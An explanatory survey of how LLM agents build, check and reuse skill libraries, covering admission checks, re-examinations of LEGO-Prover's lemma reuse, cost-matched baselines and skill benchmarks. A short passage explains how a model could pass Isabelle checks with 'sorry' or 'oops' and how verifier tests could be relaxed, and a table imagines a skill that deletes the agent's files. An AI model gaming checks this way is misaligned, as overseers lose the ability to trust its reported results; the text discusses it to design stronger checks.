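An agent can also practise without keeping a library. In self-play, a model generates its own training experience, and a training algorithm uses the results to adjust the model's weights. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Practice at the right level is easy to find in games like chess, because the opponent improves along with the player. A model that invents its own programming problems still has to find ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. PowerPlay's rule applies both to building a library and to adjusting weights, since its problem solver can be either a program or a neural network.

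Self-play leaves no readable library that another model could use. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a library can transfer between models by giving one built with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to nine new agents running on a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Seven of them found diamonds, compared with three of nine agents that started without it. But a model that has learned a skill through training doesn't have to search for it, so a badly worded description can't make it miss the skill.

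## How is a new skill checked before it is reused?

A skill library grows one entry at a time, so the software can check each new skill before storing it. Skills that a model learns in training are much harder to check this way because they are spread across its weights. An admission check can test whether a skill is correct, new, helpful to the agent, and safe to run.

A skill can pass on one of these and fail on another. Suppose the library contains `distance_2d` and all the agent's tasks involve distances on maps:

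| New skill | Correct? | New? | Helps? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `distance_2d` under another name | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Distance between points with 50 coordinates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distance between towns, treating the Earth as flat | No | Yes | Yes, for nearby towns | Yes |
| Length of a walking route, with a line that deletes the agent's files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

LEGO-Prover checks only that a lemma is correct and that its text is new. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) found no evidence that the prover directly reused any lemma that passed these checks.

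### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of correctness if the proof is complete. *LEGO-Prover* therefore counts a problem as solved only if Isabelle verifies a file that contains the original formal statement and doesn't use "sorry" or "oops", the keywords that leave a proof unfinished.

In Isabelle, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a model could use it in place of a proof of the false lemma 1 = 2 and then derive any theorem. The keyword "oops" abandons a proof, and Isabelle continues through the file without recording the theorem or reporting an error. Software that only looked for error messages would count the abandoned theorem as a success.

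A fully proved lemma can still be useless. It may be vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, Isabelle would accept a proof that x + 1/(2x) ≥ 100 for every x that is both greater than 3 and less than 2. No such x exists, so the statement has no counterexamples, but no agent can ever apply it. A rewrite that adds conditions to a seed could easily produce such a lemma. The software could guard against this by requiring one example that meets all the assumptions.

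A lemma can also repeat something the proof assistant already has. *LEGO-Prover* acknowledges that some of its lemmas are trivial or already in Isabelle's library. One example is the lemma that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for non-negative x and y. Its one-line proof cites Isabelle's theorem `sum_squares_bound`, which states the same inequality for negative numbers too, so the new lemma is correct but narrower than the existing theorem.

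Finally, the proof checker can't tell whether a lemma matches its name or description.

### How LEGO-Prover looks for duplicates

When Isabelle accepts a lemma from the evolver, LEGO-Prover compares it with the stored lemmas using `SequenceMatcher`, a tool in Python's standard library. `SequenceMatcher` finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then searches for further matches to the left and right of that run. It calculates the similarity ratio

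2M/T

where M is the number of characters in the matching runs and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts have a ratio of 1, and texts with nothing in common have a ratio of 0.

*LEGO-Prover* almost certainly admits a lemma if its similarity ratio to stored lemmas is below 0.85. The paper instead says that the "difference" must be below 0.85, but that rule would admit exact copies, whose difference is 0, and reject the lemmas least like those in the library.

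Suppose the library contains this lemma:

`(x + 3)^2 = x^2 + 2*3*x + 3^2`

Parameterisation replaces 3 with a variable:

`(x + a)^2 = x^2 + 2*a*x + a^2`

Each text has 29 characters, including spaces, so T is 58. They differ in three places, which leaves 26 matching characters. The ratio is 52/58, or about 0.90, so the filter rejects the new lemma as a near-copy, even though it covers every number instead of only 3.

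Now suppose the model restates the original lemma with a different variable and the two sides swapped:

`y^2 + 2*3*y + 3^2 = (y + 3)^2`

This also has 29 characters. The longest run it shares with the stored lemma is the nine characters `^2 + 2*3*`. To the right of that run, `SequenceMatcher` matches six more, `+ 3^2` and the space before it. M is therefore 15, and the ratio is 30/58, or about 0.52. The filter admits the new lemma even though it adds nothing.

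A complete skill also contains variable declarations and a proof, so the ratios in a real run would differ, but the filter would still compare spelling rather than meaning. This matters most for parameterisation, which often changes only a few characters.

People also prove the same thing repeatedly. In projects written for the proof assistant Rocq, Ghanbari found an average of 27.73 repeated proof goals per project. Some were exact copies, some were generalisations, and others differed only in their variable names. A filter could catch the renamed ones by standardising variable names before comparing. To detect a generalisation, it could try to derive the stored lemma from the new one and, if that succeeds, replace the stored lemma with the new one.

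### Testing skills by running them

Most skills have no formal proof, so the usual check is to run them. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFoundry*, describe a system that builds skills for scientific work from code repositories, documentation, papers and other sources. It uses three kinds of test:

- Execution tests check that the skill runs with the inputs and software it is supposed to need.
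- System tests cover skills that depend on special infrastructure, such as a computing cluster.
- Synthetic-data tests give the skill made-up inputs, and check that it accepts every required argument and produces the same output each time.

If a skill fails, the system repairs and retests it until it passes, or removes it if it can't be repaired. As a result, all 286 skills in the library had passed when Shen and colleagues described it.

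SkillFoundry checks novelty separately by searching two public skill collections for a skill that does the same task. It found no match for 71.1% of its skills. When it finds a match, it discards the new skill if the method is also the same, and merges the two if they complement each other. Unlike LEGO-Prover's filter, this comparison considers what a skill does, but it depends on the search finding the right entry.

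A synthetic-data test can show that a skill's output is stable without showing that it is correct. For example, a distance function that always returned 5 would be stable. Shen and colleagues describe their validation as only a screening step and test usefulness separately on MoSciBench, a benchmark of scientific analysis tasks from six datasets. A coding agent's average accuracy rose from 61.19% without the skills to 66.73% with them. Its code ran successfully on every task both with and without the skills, so checking only execution would have shown no difference.

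The gain is small. The reported percentages are consistent with datasets of 13 to 17 tasks each, 88 in total. If those are the true sizes, the skills helped the agent solve about five more tasks.

An execution test also needs a correct definition of success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) surveys programs that language models write for robots and other physical systems. In one analysis it cites, about a quarter of the failed robot runs involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Using a model to judge camera images isn't a reliable substitute. The best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

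### Why a generalised skill needs wider tests

The tests that came with a seed cover only a small part of what its generalisation claims to do. Suppose an agent extends `distance_2d` to any number of coordinates and also replaces the exponent 2 with a variable r:

```python
def distance(p, q, r=2):
    if len(p) != len(q):
        raise ValueError("different numbers of coordinates")
    total = sum(abs(b - a)**r for a, b in zip(p, q))
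    return total ** 0.5
```

The seed's test still passes, because the function returns 5 for (0, 0) and (3, 4). Any other test of straight-line distance would also pass, in any number of dimensions. But the last line always takes a square root, when it should take the rth root. With r = 1, the function should return 7, the distance between these points along a square grid, but it returns √7, or about 2.65.

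Adding more tests with r = 2 would never expose this error. The agent has to vary each value that the rewrite turned into a parameter, and test extreme values and combinations of inputs. It may not know the right answers for these cases, but it can check general properties. For example, doubling every coordinate should double the distance. With r = 1, the faulty function returns about 2.65 for the original points and 3.74 for (0, 0) and (6, 8), an increase of only 41%.

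Random tests can also miss faults that affect few inputs. If a skill fails on 5% of the inputs it might receive, the chance that n independent random tests all miss the fault is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 tests and 8% for 50. Li and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that learns to pick up a pot by its handle and tries the corrected program from 50 starting states before saving the fix. Fifty trials are easy to run in a simulator but much harder on a real robot. They would also miss any problem that arises only in another kitchen.

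A proof checker avoids this problem because a generalised lemma needs a general proof. Code without a proof needs more testing for each thing the rewrite allows to vary.

### Measuring whether a skill helps

A correct skill can still make an agent worse by distracting it or leading it to use a method in the wrong situation. *Synapse* (2026) cites a study of three skill libraries in which new failures offset 59% of the gains. To detect this, a system has to run the agent on tasks it didn't use to write the skill.

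*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent's performance part of the admission check. One model studies the agent's failures and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one, and another model writes it. The system then scores the agent with the revised skills on a separate validation set and keeps a short list of the best versions of the agent.

This check can admit a skill that makes the new version worse than its parent. Until the list is full, any new version gets in regardless of its score. After that, a new version only has to beat the worst version on the list, which may not be its parent. A harmful skill can therefore remain for a while, though the system limits the damage by returning the highest-scoring version at the end.

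On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury documents, the agent's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.8% in the best single run, and to 67.9% with the combined skills from several runs. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

The OfficeQA validation set had only 17 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by almost 6 percentage points. If an agent's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 17 questions has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so selecting skills on such a small set depends heavily on luck. Alzubi and colleagues also tested each OfficeQA configuration only once.

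Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, look more closely at what a skill changes. Their system runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill. It counts repairs, where the skill turns a failure into a success, and regressions, where it does the opposite. The net gain is

G = repairs − regressions

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 40 tasks alone and 22 with a new skill. The skill might have repaired two tasks and broken none, or repaired six and broken four. The net gain is the same, but in the second case the skill probably contains some bad advice. SkillGen uses both the repaired and the broken tasks to guide what the model keeps, removes, adds or emphasises in the next draft.

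SkillGen generates several drafts of a skill and selects the one with the largest net gain. It accepts that draft only if the gain reaches a minimum, which is at least one task and can rise with the number of tasks. Otherwise, the agent runs without a skill.

A small net gain can easily be due to chance, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next even when nothing else has changed. In the example with six repairs and four regressions, if each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a repair or a regression, a useless skill would still produce six or more repairs 38% of the time.

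Across eight models, SkillGen's average gain ranged from 3.27 to 10.08 percentage points on ten sets of tasks that hadn't influenced the skills. Results improved in 50 of the 80 combinations of model and task set, stayed the same in 25 and got worse in 5. Some accepted skills were still too general for the new tasks.

Selecting among drafts mattered because revision didn't reliably improve them. By the eighth round, the latest draft lowered the score by an average of 3.1 points, while the best draft so far raised it by 8.1. The 8.1-point gain is probably too high, since it was measured on the same tasks the system used to choose the best draft. The results on new tasks don't have this problem.

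A passing result also applies mainly to the model used in the test. When Ma and colleagues gave one model skills built with another, the score fell in 30% of 120 comparisons. An agent that switches to a new model should therefore repeat the check, even if the skills haven't changed.

### Checking written skills against fixed rules

Testing each new skill by running an agent with and without it takes a lot of computation. Checking skills against fixed rules takes less, but the skills need a regular structure. In *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) convert written instructions into typed contracts, which list when to use a procedure, its input and output types, what must be true before and after it runs, and any side effects.

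A language model drafts each contract from similar passages in the library. A program without a language model then makes four checks:

- Coverage: do the words in the contract appear in the original passages?
- Binding: do the passages mention each required input?
- Replacement: can a call to the contract replace the passage without breaking the document's structure?
- Risk: does any attached code contain a dangerous operation, such as deleting files or contacting an undeclared server?

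The first three scores count in the contract's favour, and risk counts against it. A high enough risk score leads to rejection regardless of the other scores. The system drafted contracts for 149 groups of passages from 500 skill documents and approved 80 of the contracts.

It also rejected all 30 deliberately bad contracts the researchers made as a test. But they had used the same 30 to set the approval thresholds, so this isn't an independent measure of the error rate. Even if it made no errors on 30 new examples, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

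None of these checks runs the procedure. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent has to pick up a mug before heating it. If the original instructions had these steps in the wrong order, a contract could repeat the mistake and still pass. Only the risk check concerns safety, and it can find only the kinds of danger its rules describe.

An agent using GPT-4o mini won 82 of 402 ALFWorld games with the converted library and 47 with the original documents. It also used 22.8% fewer input tokens with the converted library. The researchers credit the clearer format, which gives the agent a summary of the procedure and the exact wording of the commands, so the comparison isn't evidence that the four checks select useful skills. The agent's score fell by 27% when it could retrieve the approved contracts without the documents that called them.

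### Using a model as the verifier

A language model can write tests for a skill when no one has supplied any. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one session of a model to write the skill and a separate session to verify it. The verifier is given the task, its input files and the skill's output, but not the skill or the reasoning behind it. The verifier is therefore less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes, although both sessions use the same model and may miss the same errors.

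The process works as follows:

1. The writer drafts a skill and runs it on the task.
2. The verifier writes tests for the output.
3. If a test fails, the verifier explains why, and the writer revises the skill. The tests stay the same during these revisions.
4. Once all the tests pass, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. The writer learns only whether the skill passed.
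5. If it failed, the verifier makes its own tests stricter and the process continues.

The system allows up to 15 revisions and five rounds of hidden tests per task. The verifier's tests stay fixed during revisions so that the verifier can't relax them, and the hidden tests show when the verifier's tests are too easy.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% of 85 SkillsBench tasks with these skills, 53.5% with human-written skills and 30.6% with none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people.

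However, the system built a skill for each task and used that task's hidden tests to decide whether to continue and which version to keep. It then measured success on the same task. The agent without skills had no such feedback. The comparison shows that the process can find a skill that works for a known task, but not how well the skill would work on a different one. The skills also raised six other models' scores by about 35 to 44 percentage points, but again on the tasks the skills were written for.

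Self-checking alone helped much less. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Anthropic's skill-writing tool in which one model session drafted, tested and revised its own skills at least three times. With these skills, the agent passed 34.1% of tasks, close to the 30.6% it passed without skills. Writing skills once without revising them gave 32.0%, and adding a prompt to reason step by step gave 30.7%.

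A model that has misunderstood a task can put the same mistake in both the skill and the test. For example, if it treats a file's distances as miles when they are in kilometres, it may write a test that expects miles. A separate verifier might catch the mistake, and a hidden test would expose it. The gap between 34.1% and 71.1% could come from either the verifier or the hidden tests, so this comparison doesn't show how well a separate verifier works on its own.

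### Checks after a skill enters the library

A skill can stop working even if nobody edits it. Suppose `distance` takes its points from another skill that reads maps. If an update makes that skill return each point as text, such as "5, 5", `distance` will fail, even though it still passes its own tests. Two skills that each work on their own can also conflict, for example if one returns kilometres and the next needs its input in miles.

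*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls the build-up of such faults "skill technical debt". Its system stores a five-part contract for each skill: the conditions for using it, the operation, the output, a validator that checks the output, and the known ways the skill can fail. For `distance`, the conditions would include having two points with the same number of coordinates, and the validator might reject negative results.

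SkillOps then measures the health of each skill in five ways:

- Utility is the share of recent calls in which the skill was successful.
- Redundancy reflects how many equivalent skills the library contains.
- Compatibility is the share of its connections to other skills in which the output of one fits the input of the next.
- Failure risk is how often the skill has failed.
- Validation gap is 1 if the skill has no validator and 0 if it has one.

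The overall score is the average of the five measures, with redundancy and failure risk each subtracted from 1 because high values of them are bad. A skill with a utility of 0.6, no redundancy, a compatibility of 0.5, a failure risk of 0.2 and no validator would score (0.6 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0)/5 = 0.58.

The system can merge duplicates, repair or retire skills, add missing validators, and insert adapters between skills that don't fit together. In the map example, an adapter would turn the text "5, 5" into a pair of numbers. These steps follow fixed rules and need almost no calls to a language model. But the merge rule matches skills with identical code, so it can miss skills that do the same thing in different ways.

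Risk can also spread from one skill to those that depend on it. SkillOps calculates

new risk = (1 − α) · own risk + α · highest risk among the skills it depends on

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, `distance` has a risk of 0.1 and the map reader has a risk of 0.9, the new risk for `distance` is 0.5. The system could then add a validator before `distance` has failed. In the experiments, this calculation made almost no difference. Success was 79.0% without it and 79.5% with it.

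In its main result, SkillOps scored 79.5% on ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.6% for the next-best system, which used a language model to choose skills. The researchers checked each plan against an annotated sequence of actions instead of having the agents carry it out in the simulator. Only an exact match counted as a success, so a different plan that would have worked counted as a failure.

Maintenance accounts for only part of the result, because SkillOps also has its own planner, which still reached 71.9% success without maintenance. Some of the other component tests are hard to interpret. Turning off adapters alone lowered success to 13.2%, far below the score without any maintenance. One possible reason is that this test also disabled the adapters the planner inserts while working on a task.

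Song and colleagues then expanded the library from 200 skills to 2,000 and raised the share of defective skills from 15% to 90%. SkillOps stayed at around 80%, while the best competitor scored 49.4% with the largest library. This comparison exaggerates SkillOps's advantage because the competitors no longer received the correct arguments for each action. Removing those arguments had already lowered the best competitor's score from 70.6% to 51.0% with 200 skills.

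A better test of maintenance is to clean the library and give it to other agents without changing anything else. Song and colleagues did this with seven agents and a library of 200 skills. The largest gain was 2.9 percentage points, for an agent that combined keyword and embedding search. Agents that used a language model or a dependency graph to plan gained less than one point. An agent given the whole library in its prompt gained nothing.

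## Are the generalised skills reused, and do they improve results?

An admission check tests a skill before anyone knows whether the agent will need it again. If a lemma helps with only one problem, the model could have written it as part of that proof, and storing it gains nothing unless the agent returns to the same problem. A library's value therefore depends on reuse. In direct reuse, a skill appears unchanged in the solutions to two or more problems. In soft reuse, the model adapts a skill to solve two or more problems.

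Most developers of skill libraries report only success rates and measure neither kind of reuse. A higher success rate isn't evidence of reuse, because a system with a library usually also calls the model more often, and the extra calls alone can solve more problems. Three papers published between 2024 and 2026 tested LEGO-Prover for both kinds of reuse, and the last two also compared it with a simpler prover at equal cost.

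### One lemma in two proofs

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) analysed logs that LEGO-Prover's developers released. The logs contain the final, successful attempt at each solved problem in four runs, for a total of 495 proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas in the library, only 1,233 (about 6%) were included in the prover's prompt in these attempts. Only one of those lemmas appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three.

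The researchers also searched for lemma names, because a search for identical text would miss a lemma if the model had added a comment or changed the spacing. Six names appeared in two proofs each, and again none appeared in three. The logs don't cover the evolver, so a stored lemma could still have helped it prove other lemmas.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 paper, when they ran LEGO-Prover with five newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, used its library the most. Over three runs on the test half of miniF2F, the prompts for its successful attempts included 721 lemmas. The names of 231 of these appeared in at least one proof, but only three appeared in a second. The other four models together produced one more repeated name. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that this one didn't count, because the name was in a faulty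 step that LEGO-Prover's repair routines had replaced before Isabelle accepted the proof.

Llama 3.1 could use a stored lemma but almost never used the same one in a second proof. The only lemma it copied word for word into two proofs was the rule a^(mn) = (a^m)^n, which is the kind of lemma a library should contain. The only lemma name it used in more than two proofs belonged to a trivial lemma, which defined f(x) as 5x + 4 and then proved that 5x + 4 = f(x).

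### Do the lemmas serve as examples?

LEGO-Prover acknowledges that many skills can't be reused directly, but calls them "very helpful as reference examples". For example, the model borrowed the induction from the lemma about 4 · 8 · 12 · … · 4n to prove a result about a different product.

To look for this kind of help, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of a lemma survives in a proof. They split both texts at the spaces into tokens and find the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a lemma L and a proof P,

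soft use(L, P) = length of the longest common sequence / number of tokens in L

If the lemma contains the ten tokens `show x + 3 = 3 + x by simp` and the proof contains `show y + 3 = 3 + y by simp`, eight tokens match in order, so the score is 0.8. Extra tokens in the proof don't change the score, because a proof should contain more than the lemma it borrows from.

A competition problem shows how the scores behave in practice. The task is to prove that

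(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) … (2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸

One retrieved lemma, which gave the same identity for any number of factors, scored 0.96 because the model copied it almost exactly. Middling scores are weak evidence of borrowing, though. Another lemma, which rewrote k¹² as (k⁶)², scored about 0.7 although the proof didn't use its method. A third, about the unrelated function 4ˣ + 6ˣ + 9ˣ, scored 0.38 because all Isabelle proofs share some vocabulary.

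The researchers then measured what share of solved problems had a lemma that scored above a given threshold in their own proof, and what share had a lemma that also scored above it in another problem's proof. At a threshold of 0.7, the second share was within one standard deviation of zero. At the threshold where it reached zero, 30–40% of solved problems still had a lemma that met the threshold in their own proof. The identity above helps explain this, because it holds for any number of factors, but few other problems multiply sums of powers of 2 and 3.

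A comparison with stored lemmas that the search hadn't retrieved, and that the model therefore never saw, makes the result more convincing. The retrieved lemmas resembled at least one proof more closely than these did, so the model was evidently borrowing from what it received. But when the researchers required a lemma to resemble two proofs, the retrieved lemmas did no better than the others.

The score would miss a lemma whose idea the model expressed in quite different words. To cover that case, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared embeddings of lemmas and proofs. Each lemma was much closer to one proof than to the next closest. This evidence is weaker because the second-closest proof can never be closer than the first. The researchers didn't show how large a gap to expect when a lemma had helped with both proofs.

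Poor retrieval may partly explain the low reuse. For some solved problems, the search returned no lemma that it also returned for another solved problem, so the prover had no chance to reuse one. A better search might have found a few more uses for the lemmas already in the library.

### LEGO-Prover and its baseline at equal cost

If LEGO-Prover hardly reuses its lemmas, something else must explain its advantage over earlier provers. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from using more computation. They compared LEGO-Prover with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which also turns an English proof into an Isabelle proof but keeps no library. They gave this baseline LEGO-Prover's routines for repairing faulty steps.

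The original comparison allowed each system the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt takes more model calls, partly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. Using token prices to estimate computation, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that a LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, an early reasoning model. For the price of 50 baseline attempts with GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover could make only nine.

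The 2026 paper extends the comparison to two open models. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Part of the test half | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 27.8% | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | All | 25.8% | 35.9% | 17.5% |
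| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 29.0% | 8.2% | 15.7% |

With GPT-4o, the lead shrank from 6.2 percentage points at equal attempts to 0.7 at equal cost. The subset had about 49 problems, so over the three runs this means 43 solutions against 34 at equal attempts, and 35 against 34 at equal cost. With o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, the lead became a deficit at equal cost, although each of those subsets had only about 24 problems.

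Cutting LEGO-Prover's run short could also be unfair, because a library needs time to grow. So Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave the baseline more attempts, until it had used about as much computation as a full LEGO-Prover run. With GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-14B, the baseline generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout the run. The researchers couldn't afford to extend the o3-mini run that far.

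Llama 3.1 was the exception. With this model, LEGO-Prover solved almost twice as many problems as the baseline at equal cost. A larger budget for extra attempts let the baseline close more than half of the gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead, so something in its design was helping this model.

To test whether the library was responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own separate stores. The prover and evolver could still request, prove and refine lemmas for a problem over many attempts, but could not reuse them on other problems. This version solved 30.9% of the test half, compared with 29.0% for the ordinary system. The difference is within the variation between runs, so sharing lemmas between problems gave no detectable benefit. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 may be better at improving a faulty proof than at writing a correct one from scratch.

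Separating the stores is the best test of the developers' claim about reference examples, because it doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. If lemmas from other problems had helped in any way, including inside the evolver, the score should have fallen. However, the full test covers only one small model. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had tried the same separation in 2024 with GPT-4o mini, on 12 problems and in two runs. The version without sharing solved one fewer problem. The lemmas that might have made the difference were very simple, such as a² ≥ 0, and it wasn't clear that the model had used them.

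### Two libraries of Python functions

The re-examinations also cover two systems that write Python functions to answer mathematical questions. TroVE, from 2024, generates 15 programs for each question and takes a majority vote on the answer. Five programs do not use the library, five create a new function for it, and five may call functions already in it.

When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE on 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset, its final libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once. The researchers then replaced the five programs that could call the library with more of the other two kinds, and accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested.

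TroVE reused its functions far more on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables. With Llama 3.1, about 21% of the programs that had access to the library both called a stored function and gave the right answer. But the functions were mostly trivial, such as `sum_column` and `median`, and some were wrong. For example, `is_cube(x)` checks whether x³ = x, so it accepts only −1, 0 and 1 and rejects other cubes such as 8.

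To compare TroVE with direct answering at similar compute, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues asked the model for 15 direct answers and took a majority vote, which used slightly fewer tokens than TroVE. With Llama 3.1, the majority vote scored higher than TroVE on nine of ten question sets, including TabMWP (64.1% against 57.2%). With the older CodeLlama, it scored higher on six of ten.

CodeLlama's results also show that accuracy gains can be misleading evidence of reuse. TroVE beat the direct answers by 5.0 points on precalculus and 2.4 on algebra. But in the runs whose libraries the researchers inspected, no correct solution in either subject called a stored function, so reuse can't explain those gains. Perhaps asking the model to write a general function before applying it improved its reasoning.

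AgentOptimizer came closer to what a library should do, because it built functions on 20 training problems and made them available for 80 others. With GPT-4o, the agent called these functions in many of its correct solutions. One run produced `calculate_distance_2d` and another produced `calculate_distance_3d`, and each contributed to one correct answer.

But reuse didn't improve the results. With its library, the agent solved 64.2% of the geometry problems and 61.7% of the precalculus problems, compared with 66.3% and 63.3% without it. The version with a library also cost six to nine times as much, mostly because of the training stage. A library can save work only if it contains something the model would otherwise struggle to produce, and most of these functions were thin wrappers around SymPy, a Python package for algebra. The agent without a library could also run Python, so it could call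 SymPy directly.

### How far the negative results reach

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out LLM agents building useful libraries. They tested three systems, using models from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model might write more general lemmas or recognise more often that an old one applies, but it might also need the library less.

Measured reuse also depends on the benchmark. If no two problems need the same lemma, even a perfect library will show no reuse. LEGO-Prover's developers made a similar point about miniF2F. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied, and that standard Python packages already cover what they share. The 2026 paper proposes building a test set from a known library, so that researchers would know in advance how much reuse was possible.

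The replication also leaves some doubt about the original results. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment with the same model because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover solved only 25.8% of the test half, about half its published score, while the baseline came close to its published score. The original prompts may have suited the older model better. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked this in a small test on 5% of each half, rewording the prompts in five ways, but LEGO-Prover solved no additional problems with the new wordings. The doubt affects the comparison of scores more than the finding about reuse, which also holds in the original GPT-3.5 logs.

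The results also do not cover every way of generalising skills. VeriBase's generalised programs and theorems, for example, did help an agent with its programming tasks.

### Training an agent to reuse its skills

All three of these systems use prompts to make the model write and use skills, whereas SAGE trains the model to do both. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests SAGE in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. AppWorld's 750 tasks are grouped into 250 scenarios. The three tasks in each scenario have nearly the same instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the agent must message certain relatives or flatmates who don't have an account with a payment app.

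During training, the agent attempts two tasks from the same scenario in a row and can use any function it writes during the first task in the second. Each task earns up to one point for completion. If the agent solves the second task using a function from the first, the second task earns a bonus point. The first task also earns a bonus point if the agent solved both. This rewards the agent for writing functions that are useful later, which an ordinary reward for each separate task wouldn't do. The prompt asks for parameters instead of fixed values, so the agent parameterises its solutions as it writes them.

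The model, Qwen2.5-32B, was too weak to learn this from scratch, so the researchers first trained it on 1,129 examples produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over three evaluations on 168 test tasks.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three solved | Steps per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
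| The same, after Claude's examples | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, with its library empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first and last rows: 8.9 points more complete scenarios and 59% fewer tokens. The library is responsible for only part of this, because training on Claude's examples alone cut the number of tokens below SAGE's. The last two rows isolate the library's effect better, because they use the same trained model. With the library, the agent used about 24% fewer steps and about 24% fewer tokens.

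The library barely changed the number of tasks solved, about 121 compared with 120, but it raised the share of fully solved scenarios by 5.9 points. This can happen if the solved tasks fall in the same scenarios more often, as one would expect from reuse, because a function that works for one user probably works for the next, and a faulty one can make all three tasks fail.

Unlike most studies, this one measured reuse. The trained agent used stored skills more often than the untrained model and succeeded more than twice as often when it did. But the tasks that shared skills differed in little more than the user and a few details, and in the main test the software identified for the agent which earlier tasks belonged to the same scenario.

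Without that help, the result depended on how the system retrieved functions. Matching tasks by their wording worked almost as well, because instructions within a scenario share many words. When the system instead retrieved functions by their embedding similarity to the task, the agent solved 66.3% of tasks, fewer than with an empty library.

Wang and colleagues didn't match the training computation. SAGE made 384 practice attempts per training step, and the ordinary version made 288. The token counts also leave out the text the model reads, including the retrieved functions. But the counts do show that the trained agent wrote less when it had skills to call, so its gain in complete scenarios didn't come from writing longer solutions.

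### Can a written skill help with another version of a task?

Written skills pose a similar problem, because an agent may write good instructions for one task that are of little use for the next. On SkillsBench, the benchmark used to test CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill, human-written skills clearly help, but self-written ones don't help on average. However, Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillEvolBench* that the agents in that comparison wrote their skills before attempting the task. They had no solution to generalise from, so the result is weak evidence about skills drawn from experience.

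Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) let some of the agents practise first in *SkillLearnBench*, a benchmark of 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or analysing stock prices, with 100 versions in total. A model writes skills for a task from a single version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them on all the versions. The researchers compared four ways of writing skills, each with six models, and the table shows averages over those six models.

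| Source of the skills | Success rate | Skills the agent used | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | – | 727,000 |
| Model, in one pass | 30.4% | 71.0% | 461,000 |
| Model, revised after its own attempt | 31.1% | 66.9% | 390,000 |
| Model, revised with hints from a teacher | 27.5% | 60.2% | 528,000 |
| Model, following a structured procedure | 27.3% | 84.5% | 406,000 |
| Humans | 74.5% | 87.7% | 590,000 |

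Self-written skills roughly tripled the success rate, but it remained far below the rate with human-written skills. The choice of tasks exaggerates both gaps, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without skills and could solve with the human-written ones.

The skills carried over to new versions, with success about as high on versions that the skill's writer hadn't seen as on the one it had. Their main weakness was that they missed part of the method, so most of them worked for some versions and failed for others. Using a skill more often didn't solve this, as skills from the structured procedure were used the most and had the lowest success rate.

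The benchmark doesn't equalise computation between runs with and without skills, but the agent used fewer tokens with them, so longer attempts can't explain the improvement. These counts exclude the tokens used to write and revise the skills. Judging whether a skill saves computation overall would require spreading those tokens over the versions it helps with.

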